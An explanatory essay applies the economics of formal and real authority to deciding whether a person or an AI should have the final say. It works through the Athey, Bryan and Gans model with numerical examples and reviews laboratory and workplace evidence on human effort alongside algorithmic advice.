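# Formal and real authority when decisions are delegated to AI

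## The right to decide and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a final decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision. Economists use the two terms to study organisations in which one party has the right to decide and another has the information. In 2020 Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans built on a 1997 model of bosses and subordinates to ask whether a firm should give formal authority to a person or to an AI.

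In hiring, the person with formal authority may not have real authority. Many firms let an AI sort applications and send its recommendations to a manager, who decides. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) simulated this arrangement with 528 people who screened résumés alongside an AI. The researchers built varying degrees of racial bias into the AI's recommendations. The jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, and the candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the bias was severe, people's choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's advice, the trade publication HR Dive reported. The participants had formal authority because they could depart from that advice, but it is less clear whether they had real authority.

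*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a theory around this gap. The principal is the party on whose behalf someone makes a decision, such as a firm's owner, and she allocates the right to decide. The agent works for her and has preferences of his own. Companies have several layers of such pairs. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, approving them without the information needed to judge them. The party above could always say no, but she holds back when the party below knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

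### How the model works

The principal and the agent can carry out one project from a list of at least three, or none. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. The projects look identical until somebody pays to learn what they are worth, and some are harmful enough that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. (A manager who hires a name drawn from a hat may well wish she had left the post vacant.)

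The principal gets B from her favourite project, and the agent gets b from his. His benefit might be perks, new skills, a chance to show ability, or less work. She gets αB if his favourite goes ahead, and he gets βb if hers does. α and β measure congruence and are above 0 and at most 1. At 1, the other side's favourite is as good as one's own.

The agent chooses e, the probability that he finds out what every project is worth; with probability 1 − e he finds out nothing. The principal chooses her own probability, E, in the same way. Learning takes effort, and each extra point of probability takes more effort than the one before. In the basic model, the agent gets a fixed wage and no contract can describe the projects in advance, so the principal can settle beforehand only who will have the right to choose.

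Suppose the principal keeps the right to decide. If she learns the answer, she picks her own favourite and gets B. If only the agent learns it, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, because αB is better than the zero she would get by refusing and the loss she would risk by choosing for herself. He then has real authority without formal authority. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. Before the cost of effort, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB and his is Eβb + (1 − E)eb.

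An ignorant principal automatically approves the agent's proposal only if alpha is positive. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that she still has some leverage if one of the plausible projects would lose her money and the agent can prove what he knows, because she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the losing one.

### Initiative and loss of control

How much should the principal look into things herself? If she learns the answer she gets B. If she does not, she still gets αB whenever the agent has learned it, which is worth αeB on average. What she gains by knowing is the difference, and she keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in:

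(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of checking

She checks more when she has more at stake, and less when the agent is more diligent or the option he prefers suits her better. With B = 100 and α = 0.8, knowing the answer is worth 100 to her if the agent never finds it, 60 if he finds it half the time, and 36 if he finds it 80% of the time.

When the principal knows the answer, she does what she likes regardless of the agent's work. His work benefits him only when she doesn't know, so he also adds effort until the expected gain, (1 − E)b, equals his marginal cost. The more she checks, the less he tries to find out. A boss with the right to overrule her subordinate therefore discourages the work she relies on when she has no time to check.

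She can remove the threat by giving him the right to decide. The agent then gets b whenever he learns the answer, and βb only when he has learned nothing and takes her suggestion, so he puts in more effort. But she loses control, since his favourite wins when both of them know the answer, and she has less reason to learn it. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should tend to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, and decisions too new for them to have any expertise. The people at the top of a firm should keep control of its core business, which they know from long experience.

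The same logic implies that a principal can gain from being too busy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B = b = 100 and α = 0.8, and that effort reduces the agent's payoff by 50e² and the principal's by 60E². Both conditions hold when E = 0.5 and e = 0.5. The principal gets 50 from the cases where she knows the answer and 20 from the cases where only the agent does, minus 15 for her effort, for a net payoff of 55. If she has so much other work that her effort reduces her payoff by 90E² instead, she cuts E to 0.2, the agent raises e to 0.8, and her net payoff rises to 67.6.

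This works because his favourite suits her fairly well. With α = 0.2 and everything else the same, the extra load lowers her payoff from 42.4 to 32.5, because he mostly uses his added initiative to pursue options she does not want.

A principal with time to spare cannot credibly promise to check less. In the example with α = 0.8, suppose she promises E = 0.2. If the agent believed her and chose e = 0.8, she would then find it worthwhile to raise E to 0.3, and he can work that out in advance. Similarly, a boss might be better off if she could commit herself to playing golf, but nobody has reason to believe that she will stay on the course. Having too many subordinates makes the promise credible, because she then really cannot check. Aghion and Tirole, who give the golf example, show that in their model the best number of subordinates always leaves her overloaded, in the sense that one more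 would lose her money if the subordinates' behaviour stayed the same. Urgency also weakens her control, because the sooner a decision must be made to be worth anything, the more likely she is to approve it without checking it properly.

In this example, the principal would do even better by handing over the right to decide. The agent would then search until he was certain of the answer, and she would get 80 without checking. So overload matters mainly when delegating the decision is too dangerous, for instance because the agent could sometimes choose something very bad for her.

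### Initiative and monitoring

Most people expect workers to behave better when they are watched more closely, and Aghion and Tirole agree that this is right for a different kind of problem from the one they study. In what economists call a monitoring model, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong. A borrower should not default on purpose, a taxpayer should not cheat, and a manager should not embezzle. More checking makes wrongdoers more likely to be caught, so behaviour improves.

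In the initiative model, nobody knows beforehand which project is right, and the agent's job is to find out. If the principal finds out for herself, the agent's discovery becomes irrelevant. The outcome also becomes a worse measure of his work, because it depends less on what he did.

More oversight can increase or reduce effort, depending on the task. If a recruiter is told to read every application, his boss can check a sample for signs that he skipped some, and he will skip fewer. If he is told to find the best candidate, but his boss reads every application herself and hires her own favourite anyway, he has little reason to search hard. Anyone who proposes more oversight therefore needs to say whether the aim is to catch known faults or to find an answer that nobody has yet.

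### Laboratory tests

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned the model into a card game and ran several variants of it with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent faced 36 cards, one of which was face up and worth 10 points to each player. The face-down cards were a red card (the principal's favourite), a blue card (the agent's favourite) and 33 cards worth nothing. Each player's favourite was worth 40 points to that player and either 20 or 35 to the other. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick a card or give it to the agent. Each player then bought a chance of seeing all the cards, at a price that rose from almost nothing for a small chance to 25 points for certainty. Finally, the player without the right to pick recommended a card, and the other player picked one.

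Alpha, measured from the guaranteed 10 points, was 1/3 when the agent's preferred option paid the principal 20 points and 5/6 when it paid her 35. The theory predicts that she will keep the right to decide when alpha is 1/3 and delegate it when alpha is 5/6.

Players rubber-stamped recommendations much as predicted. Those who had the right to pick but had not seen the cards followed the recommendation 94.1 percent of the time as principals and 96.5 percent as agents. But in the two versions with alpha at 5/6, where principals should always have delegated, they did so only 35.5 and 42.7 percent of the time, even though those who delegated earned about 30 and 45 percent more, respectively. Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled. Principals who had delegated, seen the cards and then watched the agent pick his own favourite were less likely to delegate in the next round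 than principals who got the same payoff without seeing the cards.

The agents without authority also put in less effort than the theory predicts. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 28.5 and 50.3 percent of their effort choices were zero, although a 5 percent chance of seeing the cards cost only about 0.06 of a point. Fehr and colleagues interpret this as a loss of motivation beyond what the money explains. They still judge the 1997 model very useful, because behaviour shifted between versions in the directions it predicts.

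That extra loss of motivation does not seem robust. In *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) repeated the game in a preregistered experiment with 202 participants in Fribourg, using the payoffs of the two versions with alpha at 5/6. In both versions, the theory predicts an effort of 35 from agents without authority. These agents averaged 36.9 and 34.3 in Fribourg, compared with 26.4 and 17.3 in the earlier Zurich experiment.

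A bigger problem for the theory is that agents responded only weakly to the checking they expected. The model predicts that an agent who expects ten points less effort from the principal will add six points of his own. In Zurich, agents added 1.6. In Fribourg, contrary to the prediction, agents who expected ten points more effort from the principal put in about 1.6 points more themselves. These are correlations between agents' guesses and their choices, and hard workers may assume that other people work hard too. Still, they are poor support for the claim that checking discourages initiative.

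Better support comes from a game in which the worker sees whether his boss is checking before he decides how much information to gather. Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens (2010), in *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes*, ran it with 170 students in Amsterdam. A manager could pay 10 points to see everything the worker found out, and so pick her own favourite project. This differs a little from the 1997 model, where she investigates for herself. The worker's favourite project paid him 100 points. In one version, the manager's favourite paid him only 15, and checking sharply reduced the workers' information gathering. Managers seem to have understood this, because they checked only 19 percent of the time.

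In another version, the manager's favourite still paid the worker 80. Managers checked 75 percent of the time. The share of workers who gathered information fell from 77 percent without checking to 60 percent with it, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the manager and worker had the same favourite, workers gathered more information if the manager checked, perhaps because they took the checking as a sign of interest. So the discouragement that Aghion and Tirole describe does occur, at least when the worker can see the checking and stands to lose a great deal from it. The evidence for it is weak when he loses little or has to guess how closely the manager is checking.

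## Who should have the final say, the person or the AI

Aghion and Tirole's principal has to put in effort to find out which project is best. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) give her an AI that does this instead. With probability E, the AI learns what every project is worth and can pick out her favourite. Otherwise it learns nothing. Using it takes no extra effort, so E depends on the technology rather than on how hard she works, and both sides know its value. She decides only who gets formal authority.

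Two of their examples are a self-driving truck and a hiring tool. A truck driver may cope better than the software with unusual roadworks, but may also want to speed or go through a friend's town for lunch. A hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that are not in the CV, but may also want to discriminate by race or gender.

The principal moves first and puts either the agent or the AI in charge. The agent then chooses how hard to work, knowing who will have the final say but not whether the AI will find the answer. Whichever of the two is not in charge reports what it has found, and the one in charge can verify the report before picking a project.

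### Why the agent works harder when he is in charge

As in the 1997 model, whoever is in charge but knows nothing accepts the other's recommendation. So it matters who is in charge only when the agent and the AI both know the answer. The agent would then pick his own favourite, and the AI would pick the principal's. The principal's expected payoff is:

- Human in charge: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- AI in charge: EB + (1 − E)eαB

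The agent's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of his effort, g(e), is:

- Human in charge: eb + (1 − e)Eβb
- AI in charge: Eβb + (1 − E)eb

If the human agent worked equally hard either way, the principal could never lose by putting the AI in charge. She would gain (1 − α)B whenever the agent and the AI both knew the answer, and nothing else would change. The only reason to leave the agent in charge is therefore that he may work harder when he has the final say.

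When he is in charge, finding the answer gets him b, but he gives up what the AI's recommendation would have brought him, which is Eβb on average. When the AI is in charge, he is in the same position as under a principal who keeps the right to decide. His expected gain again has to equal the marginal cost of effort, g′(e), so his effort conditions are:

- Human in charge: (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)
- AI in charge: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

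Since β is at most 1, the person gains at least as much from effort when he is in charge as when the AI is, so he works at least as hard. Athey said in a Stanford business school article about the model (Miller, 2020) that a firm might want to leave people in charge even if the AI would decide better, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention.

A more capable AI reduces the person's effort whoever is in charge. When the AI is in charge, his work is wasted more often. When he is in charge, his work is never wasted, but the AI gives him a better fallback if he finds nothing, especially if he likes what it would choose. Each extra point of E reduces his gain from effort by b when the AI is in charge, but only by βb when he is.

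### When the AI should decide

The principal should always put the AI in charge if E is at least α. The AI working alone brings her EB on average, and an agent in charge who knows the answer brings her αB, so even an agent who always found the answer would do no better.

If E is below α, the AI should be in charge only when authority does not raise the agent's effort by too much:

effort with human in charge ÷ effort with AI in charge ≤ (1 − E) / (1 − E/α)

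Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort e reduces the agent's payoff by e²/2, that α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and b = 0.8, and that the AI finds the answer 60 percent of the time.

| | No AI | Human in charge | AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's effort | 0.8 | 0.656 | 0.32 |
| Chance that nobody finds the answer | 0.2 | 0.138 | 0.272 |
| Principal's payoff | 0.72B | 0.797B | 0.715B |

The right-hand side of the rule is 1.2, so the human should be in charge if authority raises his effort by more than 20 percent. Authority more than doubles his effort. The principal loses about 0.039B on average because the human picks his own favourite when both he and the AI know the answer. But she gains about 0.121B from his extra effort in the cases where the AI finds nothing. With the AI in charge, she does slightly worse than with no AI.

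For this cost function, when α is greater than β, the AI should have the final say once E exceeds (2α − 1 − αβ) / (α − β). This threshold is about 0.883 in the example, so an AI that finds the answer 85 percent of the time should still only advise.

With this cost function, the principal never does worse by putting the AI in charge if α and β are equal, even if both are 0.9. An agent who is nearly as happy with the AI's choice as with his own doesn't work much harder when he has the final say. Human authority can be better only if α is greater than 1/(2 − β), so α must always be greater than β. For example, α has to be above 0.59 when β is 0.3, and above 0.83 when β is 0.8.

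The agent's choices therefore have to suit the principal better than the principal's choices suit the agent. In hiring, for example, a manager who will work beside the new recruit every day may care a great deal which of several good candidates gets the job, while the firm's owner would be happy with any of them.

The working paper also applies the rule to a family of cost functions, g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), but its formula seems to be wrong. By the paper's own effort conditions, authority multiplies the agent's effort by ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ). The printed formula has the fraction upside down and uses γ as the exponent instead of 1/γ. With the corrected formula, the AI should be in charge when γ is high enough, whereas Athey and colleagues conclude that it should be in charge as long as γ is not too high. When γ is high, effort responds little to rewards, so the agent works about equally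 hard whoever is in charge, and there is little reason to give him the final say. In the example, where γ is 1, the human should be in charge; the AI should take over if γ is above about 3.9. The general rule does not depend on this formula.

The laboratory agents in Zurich and Fribourg barely adjusted their effort to the checking they expected, so they behaved more like people with a high γ. If workers in firms are like them, the case for human authority is weaker than the example suggests.

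### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the AI either finds the right answer or stays silent. Current language models often give a wrong answer instead. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one made abstaining the only right response, but it raised the average abstention rate by only about 5 percentage points. Abstention rates varied much more between models. With the correct answer listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time.

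Knowing a lot and knowing when not to answer are also separate skills, so a single number E cannot describe both. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

Confident mistakes by the AI strengthen the case for human authority, if the person sometimes knows better. Suppose that one in ten of the AI's picks in the example is worthless to both sides and that only an informed agent can tell. The principal loses 0.06B if the AI has the final say, but only about 0.016B if the human agent does, because he overrides the AI whenever he has found the answer himself and works slightly harder now that his fallback is worse.

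In the model, the AI also has exactly the same objective as the principal. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that giving an AI the correct objective is still difficult, since somebody has to define what the principal wants and put it into digital form. An AI that pursued only part of her objective would be worth less than E implies.

Everyone in the model knows how capable the AI is. In practice the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess does more damage if the AI is in charge. If the agent in the example thinks E is 0.9 when it is 0.6, his effort falls from 0.32 to 0.08 with the AI in charge, and the principal's payoff drops to 0.629B. With the human in charge, his effort falls only from 0.656 to 0.584, and she still gets 0.775B.

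The person's pay is fixed, so the principal cannot motivate him with a bonus instead of authority. Authority motivates him only if he cares which option is chosen. A truck driver may well have a favourite route, but a clerk who checks how an AI has sorted invoices probably has no preferred category for each invoice. Having the final say would not give the clerk much reason to check more carefully. Letting him correct the AI might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as catching its mistakes.

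### Evidence from real workplaces

Field studies of restaurant inspections, environmental enforcement and child protection show how well people and algorithms decide under different arrangements. None directly measured how hard the decision-makers worked, so the model's central claim about effort remains largely untested.

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied a US city that gave its restaurant inspectors algorithmic recommendations and let them decide where to go. An earlier draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the city's pilot in early 2016. Inspectors first ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more sophisticated one also used data from the review site Yelp. Each inspector then got a list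 that mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order, with instructions to work down it.

The algorithms were much better than the inspectors at picking restaurants with violations. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 had an average violation score of 6.8, with serious violations weighted more heavily, and the algorithms' picks scored about 5 points higher. The simple algorithm did about as well as the sophisticated one. But the inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, and just 27 to 29 percent of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly.

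The inspectors might have had good reasons for passing over the algorithm's picks. They most often cited distance, but one of the algorithm's picks was often closer than the restaurant they visited next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that the inspectors did better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding the most serious violations. The comparison is limited because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were.

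This fits poorly with the model, in which a person in charge who has not found the answer accepts the AI's recommendation. The inspectors seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb instead, such as favouring older businesses. The city had told them that some of the restaurants came from its data team, but not that an algorithm had chosen them, so they could hardly judge how good the recommendations were. If the agent in the example ignored the AI completely, the principal would be back at 0.72B, the same as having no AI. Even so, the pilot doesn't show that the algorithm should have had the final say, because the city never tried that.

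In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (2026), Ferreira and Cermeño León report on a trial at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which legal analyst gets which case. The trial covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers continued to choose the cases for a randomly selected group of analysts, and an algorithm chose them for the rest, with no input from the managers.

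Analysts finished 44.1 percent of cases on time when managers assigned them and 37.8 percent when the algorithm did. After adjusting for differences between analysts and between cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that using the algorithm lowered the on-time rate by 5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time. Without those adjustments, the estimate is 4.3 points and is not statistically significant.

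The managers' advantage seems to have come from what they knew about their staff. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, while the algorithm mostly did not, and the loss was concentrated in complex cases. The algorithm had no data on qualities such as how well an analyst writes, and the agency ran it before hiring some of the analysts. So the trial supports human authority where people know things the algorithm doesn't, but it does not show that authority made the managers work harder. They may also have chosen more carefully than usual, since they had fewer analysts to consider.

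*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested what happens when people get an algorithm's advice and keep the final say. Teams of social workers in a Colorado county had minutes to decide whether to investigate a report that a child was being mistreated. For randomly chosen families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of going into foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

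Children in families with a score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. A broader index of harm, which also counted outcomes such as emergency admissions and self-harm, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams did not carry out more investigations overall, and they did not simply follow the score. They had information the algorithm lacked, especially the new allegation, because the score relied mainly on the family's past contact with the authorities.

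Letting the algorithm decide alone was not legally or practically possible, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate how well it would have performed. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

Of the evidence in these studies, the teams' discussion notes come closest to measuring effort. They suggest that workers with a score focused less on searching through a family's history and more on the current allegation and what had changed at home. The model doesn't allow for this shift, because its agent has only one kind of effort, which a better AI can only discourage.

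## When a better AI gives a worse result

A better AI finds the answer more often, but it also gives the agent less reason to look for it. Athey and colleagues show that the principal can lose more from the agent's reduced effort than she gains from the better AI. She may then prefer a worse AI than the best one available, or none.

The table continues the example with α = 0.9 and b = 0.8, in which effort e reduces the agent's payoff by e²/2. The last column assumes β = 0.3.

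| AI capability (E) | Agent's effort, AI in charge | Principal's payoff, AI in charge | Principal's payoff, human in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.8 | 0.72B | 0.72B |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.653B | 0.737B |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.715B | 0.797B |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.907B | 0.900B |
| 1 | 0 | B | 0.944B |

With the AI in charge, the principal's payoff falls as E rises to about 0.31, and it returns to 0.72B, her payoff without an AI, only when E reaches about 0.61. An AI that finds the answer half the time would therefore leave her worse off than having none. With the human in charge, her payoff rises with E almost throughout, because he dislikes the AI's choices enough to keep working. So in this example she can leave the human in charge until the AI is good enough to take over, and doesn't need a worse AI.

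For this cost function, an AI in charge beats no AI only if E is above 2 − 1/(αb). Here αb, the share of B that the agent brings her without any AI, is 0.72. If that share is below a half, any AI is an improvement. If b were 1, the agent working alone would always find the answer, and the AI would have to find it more than 89 percent of the time to be an improvement.

### When a better AI always helps

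Proposition 1 in the working paper gives two conditions. If either holds, the principal always prefers a higher E:

- α is low enough, or
- g′(e) / [g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1, where e is the agent's effort with the AI in charge.

The conditions come from comparing what she gains and loses when E rises slightly. In the extra cases where the AI finds the answer, she gets B instead of the αeB she expects from the agent, a gain of (1 − αe)B. But the agent cuts his effort by b/g″(e), and each unit of lost effort lowers her expected payoff by α(1 − E)B, since his work matters only when the AI finds nothing.

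If α is low, the agent's favourite option is worth so little to the principal that his effort hardly matters to her. The other condition holds when his effort doesn't respond much to the AI. With the example's cost function, this means his chance of finding the answer never exceeds one half. An agent who would find it 80 percent of the time on his own doesn't meet this condition. This can happen even if α is 1 and his favourite suits the principal perfectly, because he still bears the cost of the effort himself.

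With this cost function, her payoff either rises throughout or falls and then rises, so she should use the best AI she can get or none. A mediocre AI can be best, however, if the agent's effort drops suddenly. Suppose he can either search thoroughly, which finds the answer 90 percent of the time and costs him 0.4, or not search at all. With the AI in charge, he searches only if E is below about 0.44. An AI with E = 0.4 then gives the principal 0.886B, compared with 0.81B for no AI and 0.6B for an AI with E = 0.6. Leaving the human in charge of the better AI would give her 0.87B, so the weaker AI is the best choice here.

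### An AI that the agent dislikes

Even with the final say, the agent works less if he likes the AI's choices nearly as much as his own. With β = 0.8 and E = 0.3, his effort is 0.608 and the principal gets 0.665B, less than the 0.72B she would get with no AI.

Athey and colleagues suggest the odd remedy of biasing the AI towards options the agent dislikes. Suppose that whenever the AI finds the answer, it recommends an option worth 0.8B to the principal but only 0.1b to the agent. The agent now loses a lot by relying on the AI, so he raises his effort to 0.776, and the principal's payoff rises to 0.752B. She gives up 0.2B whenever he accepts the AI's recommendation, but that happens only about 7 percent of the time.

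Let ᾱ and β̄ be the shares of B and b that the biased recommendation brings the two sides. With this cost function, it pays to introduce a little bias if

(β − β̄)b(α − E) > (1 − e)(1 − ᾱ)

where e is the agent's effort with an unbiased AI. The left side reflects what the principal gains from his extra effort, and the right side what she loses from worse recommendations. In the example they are 0.336 and 0.078. (The working paper prints a slightly different condition, which does not follow from its own payoffs.) Bias doesn't help when the AI is in charge, because the agent's effort then depends only on how often the AI finds an answer.

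Athey's hiring example, which Miller describes, shows how an AI could antagonise people without being made worse. Managers who prefer to hire people like themselves will be comfortable with an AI trained on their past decisions, because it will tend to copy those decisions. To reduce the bias, the firm might widen the training data, for example by adding candidates from historically Black colleges and universities. If the managers still have the final say, the fairer AI may motivate them to read every application so that they can argue for the person who looks like them.

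That extra work doesn't help an owner who wants to end the bias. In the model, the managers' bias makes α low, which favours letting the AI overrule them, even though they will then have little motivation and do less.

The remedy also depends on people noticing when an AI pushes them towards something they dislike, and responding by doing their own research. They may go along with it instead. University of Washington researchers found that politically biased chatbots could nudge Democrats and Republicans towards opposing views, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. People may be more careful about decisions that affect their own work, but we would need separate evidence that they notice the push and do their own research.

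### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI into four types, according to who should be in charge and whether the principal wants the best AI available.

| Type | In charge | AI the principal wants | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The best available | The AI is nearly perfect and has little bias |
| Unreliable | AI | One that finds the answer less often than it could | The AI is fairly strong, the agent's favourites suit the principal poorly, and his effort responds strongly to the AI |
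| Augmentation | Human | The best available | The AI is fairly weak, the agent's favourites suit the principal well, and his effort responds weakly to the AI |
| Antagonistic | Human | One that recommends options the agent dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, the agent's favourites suit the principal well, and his effort responds strongly to the AI |

The conditions that favor an unreliable AI conflict, because a low α is a reason both to put the AI in charge and, by Proposition 1, to want the best AI. With b = 0.8, β = 0.3 and the example's cost function, whenever the AI should be in charge, having it is at least as good as having none, whatever the value of α. An unreliable AI can be the better choice only if the agent likes the AI's choices more than in this example, or if the agent's effort drops suddenly.

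### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform, and each reviewed 44 applications for a software job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he could check every decision against the candidate's score. Recruiters got their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

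He randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one right about 75 percent of the time, or none. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was. They did the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, and got feedback on all twelve. The main analysis covers the other 32 applications. It includes 162 recruiters, after leaving out 19 who failed an attention check.

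Each figure in the table for the three AI groups is the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effect for that group. On the confidence-weighted score, a decision made with extreme confidence gets 1 if it is wrong and 10 if it is right, the lowest and highest possible scores.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
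| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 60 percent longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also clicked slightly more often to reveal parts of the application, but not significantly. They made one percentage point more correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was roughly significant only on the confidence-weighted score (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the control variables).

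One other result looks odd. Recruiters reportedly followed the 75 percent accurate AI only 53 percent of the time. To be right in 75 percent of cases, they would have had to correct about 95 percent of its mistakes, which seems implausible for people who were right 72 percent of the time without it. Perhaps the AI's accuracy was different on the last 32 applications.

The experiment supports the idea that people work less when they have a better AI, but it gives only weak evidence that their decisions get worse. It also provides no evidence about who should have the final say, because the recruiters had it in every group.

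### Whether to keep the recruiters

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the behavioural economics writer Jason Collins (2024) draws a different lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the better AI got about 74 percent of decisions right, while the AI alone would have got 85 percent right. Collins argues that they relied on the AI too little, and that the firm would have done better to remove them than to keep them alert with a worse AI. The results with the perfect AI strengthen his case, since recruiters who knew that it was almost always right still got about 15 percent of decisions wrong.

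Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The instructions described the two imperfect AIs in slightly different words as well as numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". If the wording caused the effect, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

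The model allows a reply, because putting the AI in charge is different from removing the person. At E = 0.6 in the example, an AI in charge gives the principal 0.715B, and 0.115B of that comes from the agent's work when the AI finds nothing. The recruiters' AI made a recommendation on every application, so they had no such gaps to fill and could help only by spotting its mistakes. With the 85 percent AI, they overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones per 100 applications. They also had little information, since they saw only part of each candidate's qualifications and held no interviews.

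Collins is right when the AI answers every case and is more accurate than the person, and the person can't tell when it is wrong. His argument is weaker when people know something the AI does not, as the Colorado social workers did when they read a new allegation.

Other experiments mostly fit this pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When the AI was better than people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone, and when people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people were right 76 percent of the time with an AI that was 90 percent accurate, and only 57 percent of the time with a much weaker AI. The better AI helped them, but they were still less accurate with it than it was alone.

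People can improve on the AI's accuracy if they handle only the cases where it is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this arrangement was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. The people saw evidence from the AI but not its reasoning or its verdict. That may have helped, because in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's answers to questions it was unsure about adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

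### Newer evidence on AI quality and effort

Nobody seems to have repeated Dell'Acqua's experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran perhaps the closest newer test in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with bonuses for accuracy, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the estimate was 100 percent than when it was 50 percent.

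But the lost effort did little damage. In a second stage, showing people the AI's estimates cut the average time per statement from about 48 to 45 seconds and raised accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI crowds out effort, but not enough to make less precise information better. Their experiment varied how much of one AI's estimates people saw, not which AI they used, so it isn't a direct replication of Dell'Acqua's. Still, it is much larger, and it counts against using a weaker AI to keep people working.

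They also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With web search, it was right 86.4 percent of the time on its own. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent. If people decided only the 13.9 percent of cases where the model was least sure, accuracy would be 86.7 percent, just 0.3 points better than the model alone. These figures assume that people respond to a given estimate as they did in 2024. If they do, Collins's objection gets stronger as AI improves.

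Professionals doing longer tasks also seem to use better AI mainly to save time. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models each or no model. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8 percent. Models trained with more computing power did better work on their own, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. This may be partly because people's pay doubled if their work was graded 5 out of 7, and a 6 or 7 earned them nothing more. Merali (2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that models trained with more computing power did improve the quality of the work. Neither experiment suggests that better AI made the results worse.

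A less accurate AI can also be more useful for reasons unrelated to effort. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people were right 78 percent of the time with help from an AI that was right only 55 percent of the time, because its stated confidence was a good guide to when to trust it. Groups helped by an AI that was right 66 percent of the time were right between 67 and 78 percent of the time. Each group had only 21 to 23 people.

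Whether less effort is a problem depends partly on what people do with the effort they save. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who put it into other projects. A better AI then always raises total output if the workers judge the AI's ability correctly, and can lower output only if they overrate the AI. In the model by Athey and colleagues, the principal can lose even when everyone judges the AI correctly, because the agent's saved effort is worth nothing to her.

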